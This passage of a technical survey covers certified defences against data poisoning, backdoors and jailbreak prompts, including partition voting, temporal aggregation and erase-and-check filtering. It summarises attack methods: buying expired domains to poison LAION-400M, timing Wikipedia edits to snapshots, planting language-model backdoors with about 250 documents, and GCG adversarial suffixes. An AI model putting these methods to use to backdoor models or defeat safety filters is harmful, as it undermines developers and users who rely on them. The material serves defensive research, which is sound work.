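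Wang and colleagues' proof shows only that n is at least proportional to k. The conjecture also needs an upper bound on n, because if the task took far more than k examples to learn, N/n would be far below the number of poisoned examples the attack needs. The learner that remembers labels gives that bound.

### Unrelated inputs and Gaussian classes

At the other extreme, the labels of m inputs have nothing to do with one another, so a learner can only memorise them. If it has not seen x₀, it has to guess. With ten labels and 10,000 inputs, a 90% success rate takes about n = 22,000 examples. In a training set of N = 50,000, x₀ appears five times on average, and an attacker who deletes those copies leaves no information about its label. Five deletions are again a small multiple of N/n, which is 2.3.

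The third case is closer to real classification. Each of k classes is a Gaussian cloud of points around an unknown centre, and the correct label for x₀ is the class with the nearest centre. The attacker alters examples of the second-nearest class until they look like a cloud whose centre is slightly nearer to x₀. The altered training set could equally be a clean one from a different arrangement of centres, so no defence can detect the change.

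The number of examples this takes depends on how much the original and shifted clouds overlap. If x₀ is at distance 1 from the nearest centre and 2 from the next, the attacker has to replace about 38% of the second class. With 50,000 examples split evenly among ten classes, that is about 1,900 examples. In this case, a plausible learner must do better than chance with any number of clean examples and must never favour a wrong class on average.

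### Telling two distributions apart

A more general argument covers all three cases. If the correct answer on x₀ differs between two possible data distributions U and V, a learner must tell them apart to be right under both. The total variation distance δ between U and V is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example.

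Two distributions U and V at distance δ can be paired so that a draw from U equals its partner from V with probability 1 − δ. Among n such pairs, the chance that any pair differs is at most nδ. The average answer of a test on n examples therefore differs by at most nδ between U and V, so telling them apart reliably takes at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples. An attacker can use the same pairing to replace each example from U with its partner from V. This alters δN examples on average and makes the training set indistinguishable from one drawn from V.

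The two results give the conjecture's N/n only if about 1/δ clean examples are also enough, and with noisy data they often aren't. Suppose people label an ambiguous photograph "cat" 51% of the time and "dog" 49%, and the learner has to find the more common label. The total variation distance between this case and the reverse, with 49% for "cat", is 0.02. The argument above gives a lower bound of 40 examples for being right 90% of the time in both cases, but even the best possible method, a majority vote, needs about 4,100.

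With 50,000 labels for this photograph, N/n is therefore about 12. But "cat" leads by about 1,000 votes, and each inserted label reduces the lead by one. Under the conjecture, the attacker can leave half of the possible training sets unchanged, which lowers the average number of insertions to about 400, still more than 30 times N/n. This ratio grows without limit as the two shares approach 50%, so no single constant makes the conjecture true for every noisy task.

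The exact number of clean examples needed depends on another measure of difference, the Hellinger distance. *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* (2022) gives this number as inversely proportional to the squared Hellinger distance, which lies between δ² and 2δ, so the number can be anywhere from about 1/δ to about 1/δ². It is at the low end for the cluster and memorising tasks, and at the high end for ambiguous labels and for Gaussian classes whose centres are almost equally far from x₀. The proof for Gaussian classes therefore does not establish the conjecture in that last case.

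Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, studied the same two-distribution problem with contaminated data. Contaminating a share of up to about 1/n of the data raises the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor. Above that level, a slight increase in the share can sometimes multiply the number needed many times. They take these jumps as a sign that no simple formula gives the number needed, which also makes a simple exact version of the conjecture less likely.

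### Proofs for whole classes of models

Other researchers have proved results with the same scaling for a learner's average error. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who replaces a share η of the training set after seeing the test input. They assumed that some rule in a known class labels every input correctly. They measured the size of the class by its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way.

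They proved that the lowest achievable error is proportional to dη. Learning from n clean examples leaves an error of about d/n, so a poisoned share η does as much damage as cutting the training set to about 1/η clean examples. Having 50 poisoned examples among 50,000 is therefore like having only about 1,000 clean ones, as in the conjecture. Their learner also partitions the data and votes, here using about 350 models with 143 examples each. The constants in their upper and lower bounds are far apart.

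Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that when no rule in the class is perfect, poisoning adds an error of about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. Learning from n clean examples adds about √(d/n), so poisoning a fraction η of the data again adds about as much error as having only 1/η clean examples. Achieving this error requires a randomized learner. Hanneke and colleagues had proved that an attacker can at least double the best rule's error against any deterministic learner, which includes DPA.

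Chornomaz and colleagues start with a coin. The learner sees n tosses, of which the attacker may alter a share η, and must guess one more toss that the attacker has already seen. A good learner must almost always guess heads if the coin's chance of heads is ½ + √η, and tails if it is ½ − √η. Somewhere between these values, a shift of about η in the coin's chance of heads must therefore change the learner's probability of guessing heads by about √η, and the attacker exploits that point. The rate describes the hardest coin for each share of poison. Other coins, like the 51% photograph, can tolerate much more.

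### Why partition voting would be close to optimal

A defender who splits N examples among N/n models gives each model about n. Suppose a model trained on n clean examples returns the correct label with probability p and the strongest rival with probability q. DPA's certified size is then about

(p − q)/2 · N/n.

With N = 50,000, n = 1,000, p = 70% and q = 20%, this is about 12. If the conjecture holds and the base learner is the most data-efficient one available, no defence can do better by more than a constant factor. The same argument applies to Finite Aggregation.

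That constant leaves a lot of room for better defences. Even with unanimous votes, DPA certifies at most N/(2n) poisoned examples, or 25 here, while the attack on clusters and labels needs three to nine times N/n. A defence that certified ten times as many as DPA might therefore be compatible with the conjecture, and the gains from Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election fall within this range. The exact limit is hard to find even for a linear classifier. Computing how many flipped labels it takes to change the classifier's prediction is NP-complete, so *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) computes upper and lower bounds instead.

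The conjectured limit applies to the best possible defence, and ordinary training may fail with far fewer poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the number of examples needed to poison a language model hardly changed as the clean data grew, whereas the conjectured limit, N/n, grows in proportion to N.

Halving the data a learner needs doubles N/n. If the conjecture holds, methods that learn better from small datasets therefore also improve certified defences, even if they were not designed to resist poisoning. Wang and Feizi later used N/n as a practical estimate of how many base models a defender can use without losing accuracy.

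### Doubling and tripling the certificates

Wang and colleagues tested this by training DPA's base classifiers with AutoAugment, a published set of policies for randomly altering training images. They tried the policies designed for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, they tried the policy designed for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They used the same network as Levine and Feizi.

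| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed to match the original base classifier | 1/2 | 1/4 to 1/3 |
| Original numbers of models | 50, 100, 250 | 50, 100 |
| Certified attack size at similar certified accuracy | about 2 times | more than 3 times |

They increased the number of models until each augmented model was about as accurate as an original one. With 100 equally accurate models instead of 50, the 35 to 10 vote that certified 12 insertions would become about 70 to 20 and certify 24. Doubling Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 median of nine would still protect against only 18 images inserted into a training set of 50,000.

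The experiment does not isolate the effect of augmentation, and some of the improvement may come from longer training. The original classifiers trained for 200 passes over their data in batches of 128 images, while the augmented ones trained for 600 passes on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on GTSRB, in batches of 16 and with a lower learning rate.

AutoAugment's designers searched for good policies using labelled images, so a policy tuned on the data being defended could spread the influence of poison to every partition. Using the ImageNet policy on CIFAR-10 avoids this, and it also roughly doubled the certified size.

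Rezaei and colleagues tested Run-Off Election without this augmentation to keep the comparison with Finite Aggregation fair, so their certified accuracies do not include the gain from it.

### The nearest-neighbour defence

Results from an earlier defence seemed to contradict the claim that DPA is close to optimal. Jia and colleagues had certified nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by a vote among the most similar training images. They measured similarity with histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed description of the edges in an image. On CIFAR-10, these classifiers tolerated much more poison than DPA if the defender accepted low clean accuracy.

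Wang and colleagues replied that the advantage came from the learner. They used nearest neighbours as DPA's base classifier, with the same edge features. Each model takes a vote among its training images within a fixed distance of the test image and abstains if there are none. DPA's certified accuracies were then similar to those of Jia and colleagues' defence.

The hand-designed features encode knowledge about images that the original base networks had to learn from about 1,000 examples or fewer, so the new learner needs less data to reach a low accuracy. This is consistent with the conjecture, which implies that any defence clearly stronger than DPA contains a more data-efficient learner. However, the experiment tests that implication on only one rival defence and one dataset. A defence that beat DPA by a constant factor would not refute the conjecture.

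## Poisoning certificates for large and growing training sets

If the Lethal Dose Conjecture holds, a larger training set lets a defender train more models at the same accuracy and so certify robustness to larger attacks. Levine and Feizi had tested Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) on at most 60,000 training images. In 2023, Wang and Feizi ran it on all 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet, shrunk to 64×64 pixels.

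### Splitting a million images

Earlier work gave every model in the vote the same architecture, so classifying an image with k models took k times as long as with one. Wang and Feizi made the networks narrower. The computation in most layers grows with the square of the layer's width, so k networks that are each 1/√k as wide should need about as much computation as the original one. They compared votes among these narrower networks with one network trained on all the data. In the table, top-100 accuracy is the share of test images whose correct class is among the 100 classes with the most support.

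| Models k | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Top-100 accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 hours | 13.6 s | 52.5% | 52.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 3.7 hours | 26.6 s | 32.9% | 35.9% | 92.7% |
| 7 | 3.0 hours | 44.7 s | 18.6% | 26.0% | 88.7% |
| 16 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 s | 10.9% | 18.3% | 83.2% |

Training took less computation, but classification with 16 models took almost six times as long as with one. The last layer, which scores 1,000 classes, shrinks only in proportion to the width, so it accounts for most of the computation in narrow networks.

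The loss of accuracy is more serious, at 17 points with three models and 34 with 16. The networks' reduced width explains little of this loss. A single network of half the original width still reached 50.7% when trained on all the data, while a vote among four networks of that width reached 32.1%.

The vote also corrected far fewer mistakes than on MNIST, adding only three to eight points to the accuracy of one model. Wang and Feizi therefore advise defenders to judge the vote by the accuracy of a single model. A defender trains one model on smaller and smaller fractions of the data until it becomes too inaccurate. This gives the number n of examples the task needs, and the defender then uses about N/n models. One trial takes little compute, since each of the 16 models trained in 0.2 hours. The top-100 column shows that an easier task allows more models.

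Certificates were no larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a unanimous vote of 16 models withstands at most eight inserted images (0.0006% of the training set), while the median certificate on CIFAR-10 is nine images (0.018%). ImageNet has 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 times as many classes, so each class has about 1,300 examples instead of 5,000.

### What an attacker can afford

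Anyone who can publish on the web could poison far more than eight images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) examined collections such as LAION-400M, a list of 408 million image addresses with captions. The publisher doesn't distribute the images, so each user has to download them. Some of the domains on the list have since expired, and anyone can buy one and put different images at the old addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 was enough to control 0.01% of the list, or about 41,000 images, for a year.

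The attacker cannot change the captions, but can buy domains that host images whose captions suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-and-text model on it. In 60% of cases, the model assigned a chosen image to the class the attacker wanted. In a second test, a filter for unsafe images flagged the chosen image more than 90% of the time. The researchers searched two datasets and found no sign that anyone had already used the method.

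Their second attack targets Wikipedia, which publishes complete copies of itself on a predictable schedule. An attacker edits an article just before it is copied, so the published copy includes the edit even though moderators soon undo it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English articles in one copy, though limits on editing would lower that figure in practice.

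DPA could in principle certify against attacks of this size. Replacing 1,000 pictures counts as 2,000 changes, a deletion and an insertion for each picture, so the certificate would require at least 4,000 unanimous models. Each would train on about 102,000 of LAION-400M's pairs. Certifying against the $60 attack would require about 163,000 models with 2,500 pairs each, which is far too little data for a model to learn to match arbitrary pictures with text. A defender could halve the number of models by assigning pairs to partitions by a hash of the web address. This attacker cannot change the address, so a replaced picture would stay in its partition.

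### A constant number of documents

Earlier experiments on language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an unrealistic amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the share matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At the standard setting, they trained each model on 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. Each poisoned document consisted of the start of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, which taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

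The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens the smallest model was trained on and 0.00016% of the 260 billion the largest was trained on. The share of poisoned data needed therefore fell by a factor of about 22, while the number of documents stayed the same.

Fine-tuning, further training that adapts a model to a task, gave a similar result. The researchers taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the backdoor to work more than 80% of the time.

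These experiments show how few documents can plant a simple backdoor, but not whether it would survive developers' later safety training. Fine-tuning the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 examples of answering German questions in English cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The same treatment almost eliminated a German backdoor from a 6.9-billion-parameter model that the researchers had poisoned during pretraining, the initial training on general text. Earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persist more in larger models.

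A certificate that counts examples has to cover 250 documents however large the training set is, and a vote needs at least 500 models to do that. Splitting the largest model's 260 billion tokens among 500 models leaves 520 million each, enough for a model with 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The defender would replace one 13-billion-parameter model with 500 of these small models, and would get the guarantee only on inputs where all 500 agree.

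The constant number of poisoned documents helps the defender in one respect. With ten times as much text, the same 500 partitions would hold 5.2 billion tokens each, and the defence would still need to withstand only 250 documents. A developer who wanted only a fixed level of ability could eventually use the vote, because each partition would hold enough text to train a model that good. In practice, developers use extra text to train larger models. An attacker who can publish 250 documents can also usually publish thousands.

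### Resistance beyond the certified size

A vote may resist attacks much larger than its certificate covers. Wang and Feizi tested this on ImageNet with a simple backdoor. They put a black square in the middle of randomly chosen training images and changed the labels of those images to one target class. They then added the square to every test image and counted how often the classifier returned the target class:

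| Square | Poisoned images | One model | Vote of 7 | Vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 pixels | 32 | 70.3% | 47.4% | 22.5% |
| 16×16 pixels | 128 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 83.5% |
| 16×16 pixels | 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 pixel | 384 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 29.1% | 2.1% |

All these attacks use more than the eight insertions that 16 models can certify, but the vote still stopped most of the largest single-pixel attack. It hardly helped against 128 or more large squares.

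Wang and Feizi found that an attack becomes less successful when the training set shrinks and the poisoned share stays the same, which they call poisoning overfitting. Random splitting can therefore weaken an attack even though it leaves the poisoned share of each partition unchanged. With only a few poisoned images, a network can memorise them individually without learning to respond to the square in new ones. Dividing 3,843 single-pixel poisoned images among 16 models gives each about 240, fewer than the 384 that had failed against one model.

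The language-model experiments also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If that holds for each model in a vote, an attacker who cannot choose which models train on the poisoned documents would need roughly 20 times as many of them to attack 20 models as to attack one. This is unproven, and Wang and Feizi note that an attack designed to succeed at a constant share would remove the benefit.

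An attacker who can choose which partition each poisoned image joins needs to poison only a bare majority of the models. Wang and Feizi therefore replaced the sum of pixel values used to assign images to partitions with a weighted sum, using secret random weights and keeping only the remainder after division by a prime above 2⁴⁸. Without the weights, an attacker cannot easily tell which partition an image will join. The certificate holds even without this protection, because it already assumes that the attacker can choose the partitions.

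### Limiting the time instead of the number

Any limit on the number of poisoned examples is hard to justify when one person can open many accounts and keep posting. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit the time the attacker has. Each training example carries a birth date, the period in which it became available for collection. Two quantities then describe an attack, whatever its size:

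- Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began: t_end − t_first + 1.
- Duration is how long the attack lasted: t_last − t_first + 1.

Here t_end is the last collection period, and t_first and t_last are the earliest and latest birth dates of any example the attacker inserted or removed. If collection ends in month 24 and the attacker posts poisoned examples only in months 20 and 21, the earliness is 5 and the duration is 2, regardless of how many examples the attacker posts.

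Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains one new model per period on the data from the latest n periods. The latest k models vote, as in DPA.

**Earliness.** An attack of earliness τ can change only the newest τ models, because the others finished training on older data. Let a_y be the number of votes for the winning class y among the k − τ older models. The prediction stays the same if, for every rival class y′,

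a_y ≥ a_y′ + τ + t(y′),

where t(y′) is the same tie term as in DPA's certificate. The formula assumes the worst case, in which all τ newest models vote for the rival. Suppose 24 monthly models classify a headline, and the attack began at most six months ago. If 13 of the 18 older models vote for "politics" and four for "world news", the rival can reach at most 4 + 6 = 10 votes, so "politics" wins regardless of what the attacker posted.

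**Duration.** A short attack may have happened at any time, so it can affect older models too. Data from one period is used to train n consecutive models, so an attack lasting τ periods affects at most τ + n − 1 consecutive models. The prediction is certified if, for every possible position of this block of models, the winner's lead among the models outside it is at least the number of models in the block, plus one if the rival wins ties.

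A larger n gives each model more data but weakens this guarantee. When all 24 models agree and ties go to the winning class, the certificate covers attacks lasting up to 12 months if each model trains on one month of data, but only up to one month if each trains on 12 months.

### Headlines from HuffPost

Wang and Feizi tested the defence on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from February 2012 to December 2017, which the classifier had to sort into 41 news categories. For each of the last 35 months, they trained only on earlier months and tested on that month's headlines, as a company that updates its model monthly would. RoBERTa, an existing language model, turned the headlines into lists of numbers, and each voting model was a small linear classifier that took these lists as input.

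A single classifier trained on the latest month was 54.1% accurate, and one trained on the latest 12 months was 53.2% accurate. Older examples can reduce accuracy because news changes quickly. With the longer window, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 25.6% on world news but rose from 52.3% to 62.3% on travel.

Wang and Feizi report little loss of accuracy with 24 models, each trained on one month of data. A sizeable share of correct predictions were guaranteed against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to six to nine months. Clean accuracy was only about half, so even a perfect certificate could not have covered more of the headlines than that. The defence needs little computation in this setting because each month requires only one new classifier and the old ones remain usable. RoBERTa has to process each headline only once, but the guarantee does not cover poison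 in RoBERTa's own training data.

### Dates an attacker can forge

The theorems assume that an attacker cannot set an example's birth date to before the attack began. The attacker may still choose when to post, or block someone's upload and post it later. The assumption is reasonable for HuffPost, which sets its own publication dates.

An attacker who bought expired domains, as Carlini and colleagues did, would break the earliness guarantee if the defender dated each picture by when its address joined the list. A picture uploaded last week would then look several years old. It would enter the training data of the n models whose periods include the false date, and the guarantee treats those models as clean. The publication date on a web page is no safer, because the domain's new owner can write any date. Wang and Feizi suggest dating each example by when the collector first saw it, which the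 attacker cannot set. But if someone downloads a whole collection at once, every example gets the same date, which leaves only one period.

The publisher can instead store a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and users can discard pictures that no longer match. Carlini and colleagues persuaded the maintainers of six datasets to release such hashes. Checking hashes also discards pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

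If the dates are reliable, the time limit suits the Wikipedia attack well, because edits made just before one copy fall within a short period even if they affect 6.5% of the articles. But repeating the attack before every copy would lengthen its duration, and a patient attacker can exceed any limit. If models are trained monthly, an attacker who posts steadily for more than half of the voting window can control more than half of the votes. An attacker who has bought an expired domain can keep it for another year by paying only the renewal fee.

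### Certified fine-tuning of language models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* extends partition voting from labels to generated text. The developer splits the fine-tuning data, trains one language model on each part, and combines their votes on each token. The paper distinguishes two guarantees, stability (poisoning cannot change the text) and validity (poisoning cannot produce a particular harmful output).

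Suppose 20 models vote on the next word of an instruction to a payment tool. Nine vote for "pay", eight for "send", three for other words and none for "delete". One poisoned example could change the result from "pay" to "send", so the word has no stability certificate. For "delete" to tie with both leading words, the attacker must change the votes of six models, so five poisoned examples cannot force that word. The validity certificate is larger because it allows harmless changes.

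The method certified the validity of an agent's tool calls when an attacker poisoned 0.5% of the training data. With nine poisoned examples, it certified validity in more than 90% of cases over stretches of more than 20 tokens. The preference-data experiments used 20 models. That many models can withstand at most nine insertions if the rival wins ties, so the certificates were close to the method's limit.

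That limit is well below the 50 to 90 examples that planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, although those examples would have less effect if a developer divided them among 20 models. Voting also slows generation because every model has to process every token. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee.

The preference-data certificates do not cover the text used for pretraining. All 20 models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in it affects every model's vote. Extending the vote to pretraining would require training 20 models from scratch, each on a twentieth of the text, and the certificate would still cover at most nine or ten inserted documents.

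## Certificates for shifted distributions, agents and prompts

Between 2021 and 2023, Aounon Kumar, Feizi and several co-authors extended certificates beyond the label of a single input. They proved lower bounds on a classifier's accuracy when all its input images change, on the total reward of a game-playing agent, and on the share of harmful requests that a safety filter catches.

### Accuracy when all the images change

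Kumar and colleagues' 2023 paper on distribution shift bounds how far average accuracy can fall when the data changes, for example when a new camera lens tints every picture, some more than others. A certificate for one image at a fixed attack size doesn't provide this bound. The bound uses the Wasserstein distance between the old and new data distributions, which is the smallest possible average change per image when every old image is paired with a new one that has the same label. This differs from the Wasserstein distance between two images, which measures intensity moved across pixels.

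Their classifier alters each input at random once and returns the base classifier's label, with no vote. Write A(D) for its expected accuracy on data from a distribution D. For every distribution D′ within a Wasserstein distance ε of D,

|A(D) − A(D′)| ≤ ψ(ε).

The function ψ depends only on the noise and bounds the total variation distance between the randomised versions of two images a given distance apart. It must also be concave, meaning that each further unit of distance adds no more to the bound than the one before.

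The proof pairs each original image with one from the shifted distribution. If the two images in a pair are a distance t apart, their chances of being labeled correctly differ by at most ψ(t). Accuracy therefore changes by at most the average of ψ(t) over all pairs. When ψ is concave, that average is at most ψ of the average distance, and the average distance is at most ε. The bound also covers uneven shifts, such as one of size 2 in half of the images and none in the rest.

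Kumar and colleagues applied the theorem to three kinds of change in CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house numbers:

- A colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate factors 2^θ, then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1.
- A brightness and saturation shift raises or lowers the average of each.
- A hue shift rotates every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel.

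For colour shifts, the method adds Gaussian noise to the three exponents, which gives the bound ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1. Doubling the red in every picture is a shift of size at most 1, so with σ = 10 it lowers accuracy by at most four percentage points. Noise this strong usually makes one colour channel dominate the other two.

The hue certificate is simpler. If the classifier rotates each image's hue by an angle chosen uniformly at random from the whole circle, an earlier rotation makes no difference to the result. Then ψ is zero, and no hue shift can lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best network had a certified accuracy of 87.9%, which here means a lower bound on average accuracy, not a share of individually certified images. Keeping one random colour channel and blacking out the others gave 87.1% against colour shifts of any size. Both methods remove the information that the shift alters,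 which probably lowers accuracy by five or six points, judging by the 93.0% of Levine and Feizi's ordinary network.

One certificate for the whole distribution took 100,000 samples and about 25 seconds. The certified accuracy was often higher than the accuracy an undefended network achieved after the same shift. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) note in an earlier version of the paper, *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, that they tested the undefended networks on random shifts and that deliberately chosen ones could lower accuracy further.

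The theorem also covers an attacker who is limited in the average ℓ2 size of the changes but can concentrate them on the most vulnerable images. It also applies to "unlearnable" datasets, whose publishers alter the images slightly so that classifiers trained on them do well on altered data but fail on clean data. If the changes have an average ℓ2 size of 0.2 and the noise is σ = 0.4, accuracy on clean images can be at most 20 points below accuracy on altered ones, so a classifier that scores 80% on altered validation images must score about 60% or more on clean ones. Kumar and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the publisher alters each image independently, using a model fixed in advance.

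The guarantee covers only shifts that the chosen transformation can produce. If the transformation is a colour shift, for example, the distance to a foggy version of the data is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. The same is true if the proportions of the labels change, as when a hospital starts to see more patients with a disease, because each image must be paired with one that has the same label.

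### Agents that face an adaptive attacker

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who alters what the agent observes at each step. The attacker can distribute the changes across steps in any way, as long as the ℓ2 size of all the changes together is at most B. In the video game Pong, the attacker could concentrate them on the frames in which the ball approaches the paddle, which matter far more than the others.

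Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues certified that each action would stay the same. If that guarantee fails at one step, it no longer covers the total reward. Kumar and colleagues certify the total reward directly and let individual actions change. Their method, policy smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before the agent acts on it, so it needs no extra passes through the network.

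If the attacker fixed every change in advance, Cohen and colleagues' ℓ2 proof would apply. The observations of a whole game form one long list of numbers, and the attack would shift the Gaussian distribution of noisy lists without changing its shape. But an attacker who watches the agent's actions learns something about the noise the agent has just received. Suppose that in a two-step game the attacker alters the second observation only when the first action reveals that the first noise value was positive. Half of the distribution then shifts and the other half doesn't, so the result is no longer a shifted Gaussian and the proof no longer applies.

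Kumar and colleagues repair it by replacing the attacker, one step at a time, with a simpler one that is at least as harmful in the worst case:

1. They remove the attacker's own randomness. Among all the random choices the attacker could make at a given point, one does the most harm, so an attacker who always makes that choice is at least as strong.
2. They let the attacker spend any unused budget on the last observation.
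3. They move the budget towards the start of the game. Once the earlier steps are settled, the remaining noise is still Gaussian, and the worst-case damage from shifting it depends on the length of the shift, not its direction. One change at the earlier of the last two steps can therefore replace the changes at both. Repeating this puts the whole budget into the first observation.

The final attacker reacts to nothing, so the ordinary Gaussian calculation applies. If the agent reaches some result with probability at least p when nobody attacks, it still does so under attack with probability at least

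Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

An agent that wins a round of Pong 90% of the time wins at least 78% of the time against attacks of size σ/2 and at least 61% against attacks of size σ. The formula is the same as for a single image, so the guarantee is no weaker when the attacker adapts to the agent. Kumar and colleagues' reduction describes only the worst game and agent with the same win rate, so the best attack on a real game need not come at the first step. They also construct a one-step game that reaches the bound exactly.

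For rewards other than win or lose, they apply the formula to the probability that the total reward exceeds each possible value, then combine the results into a bound on the average. In Cartpole, where the agent earns a point for each step it keeps a pole balanced, the bound is the sum of the guaranteed probabilities that the pole is still balanced at each step. They estimated the probabilities from 10,000 games, with 95% confidence.

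Kumar and colleagues tested Cartpole, Mountain Car, a Pong game that ends at the first goal, and 250 steps of the video game Freeway. In Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agent's guaranteed reward was higher than the reward an undefended agent earned under an actual attack that used its budget on the steps that mattered most. An attack on the smoothed agents did far less damage than the certificate allowed, but the researchers could not tell whether the certificate was too cautious or the attack too weak. Smoothed agents are hard to attack because each action depends on one draw of noise that the attacker cannot predict.

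The guarantee was useless for a full game of Pong, which is played to 21 goals. The proof assumes that one early change can spoil every later reward, but each round of Pong barely depends on the one before. The total size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker who makes equally large changes in each of 25 rounds needs a total only five times as large as for one round. To keep the same guarantee against that total, the defender would need five times as much noise on every frame, and the agent could no longer play.

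The budget is also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a total budget of 1 spread evenly over 100 frames of 84×84 pixels changes each pixel by about a third of a brightness level. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same smoothed agents but computes the lower bound on reward directly by solving an optimisation problem.

### Harmful prompts with added tokens

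Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and users look for jailbreaks, wording that gets around the refusal. In 2023 Zou and colleagues automated the search with the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack (GCG), which finds a string of tokens to append to a request. Suffixes of 20 tokens succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5, even though the attackers could not see its internals. The suffix looks like gibberish and can be longer than the request, so a certificate that covers only small changes does not protect against it.

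*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) bounds the number of added tokens instead. Its erase-and-check procedure works with any safety filter that labels a text harmful or safe. The procedure runs the filter on the prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the procedure rejects the prompt.

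If the filter flags a request P and an attacker appends at most d tokens, erasing exactly those tokens gives back P, which the filter flags. The guarantee holds for any choice of tokens and any filter. Certified accuracy on harmful prompts therefore equals the filter's accuracy on the same prompts without an attack. This was 92% on 520 harmful requests with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a small text classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. Those 120 requests came from the same collection as the classifier's training examples, so its accuracy may be lower on other kinds of harmful request.

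This certificate is stronger than a vote because it covers only the "harmful" verdict. One flagged version is enough to reject a prompt, whereas a vote needs a majority. Kumar and colleagues argue that nobody gains by making their own harmless prompt look harmful. That holds for a chatbot user, but someone who can insert text into another person's prompt could block legitimate requests by making them look harmful.

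**The cost of checking.** If the attacker may insert one block of tokens anywhere, the procedure has to erase every possible block of up to d tokens. If the attacker may scatter single tokens through the prompt, it has to erase every possible set. With d = 20, the number of texts to check, including the prompt itself, is:

| Added tokens | Prompt of 50 tokens | Prompt of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
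| At the end | 21 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 811 | 1,811 |
| Scattered | about 10¹⁴ | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

On one graphics card, DistilBERT took 0.30 seconds per prompt when erasing blocks of up to 20 tokens. When erasing scattered tokens, it took 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens, 4.59 for up to four and 28.11 for up to six. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scatters its tokens.

Each additional check is another chance to reject a harmless prompt. For example, erasing the last three words of "How do I kill a child process in Linux?" leaves a question that a filter should flag. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would reject 2% of harmless prompts and 811 would reject 56%. The real increase is smaller because checks on nearly identical texts are not independent. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, Llama 2 accepted 97% of safe prompts and DistilBERT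 98%. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster for blocks, and Kumar and colleagues tested it only up to 12 tokens. DistilBERT still accepted 98.3% with blocks of up to 30 tokens, probably because its training set included shortened versions of safe prompts. But ChatGPT wrote all the safe prompts, and real users may ask more questions that look harmful when cut short.

Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions without a guarantee. They adapted GCG to attack DistilBERT, and adding 12 tokens made the plain filter miss every harmful prompt. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions raised detection above 90%, in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. Another version repeatedly deletes the token whose removal makes the text look most harmful. After nine deletions, it detected over 94% of harmful prompts and rejected fewer than 4% of safe ones.

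### Paraphrase and the newer prompt defences

The proof applies only if the attacked prompt contains the original request unchanged. If an attacker rewords the request, translates it or splits it across several messages, erasing tokens cannot restore it. The filter may still recognise the new wording, but the certificate does not guarantee this. The certificate also does not cover attacks that add more than d tokens, such as a long role-playing story. Kumar and colleagues name changes to the request itself as a direction for further work.

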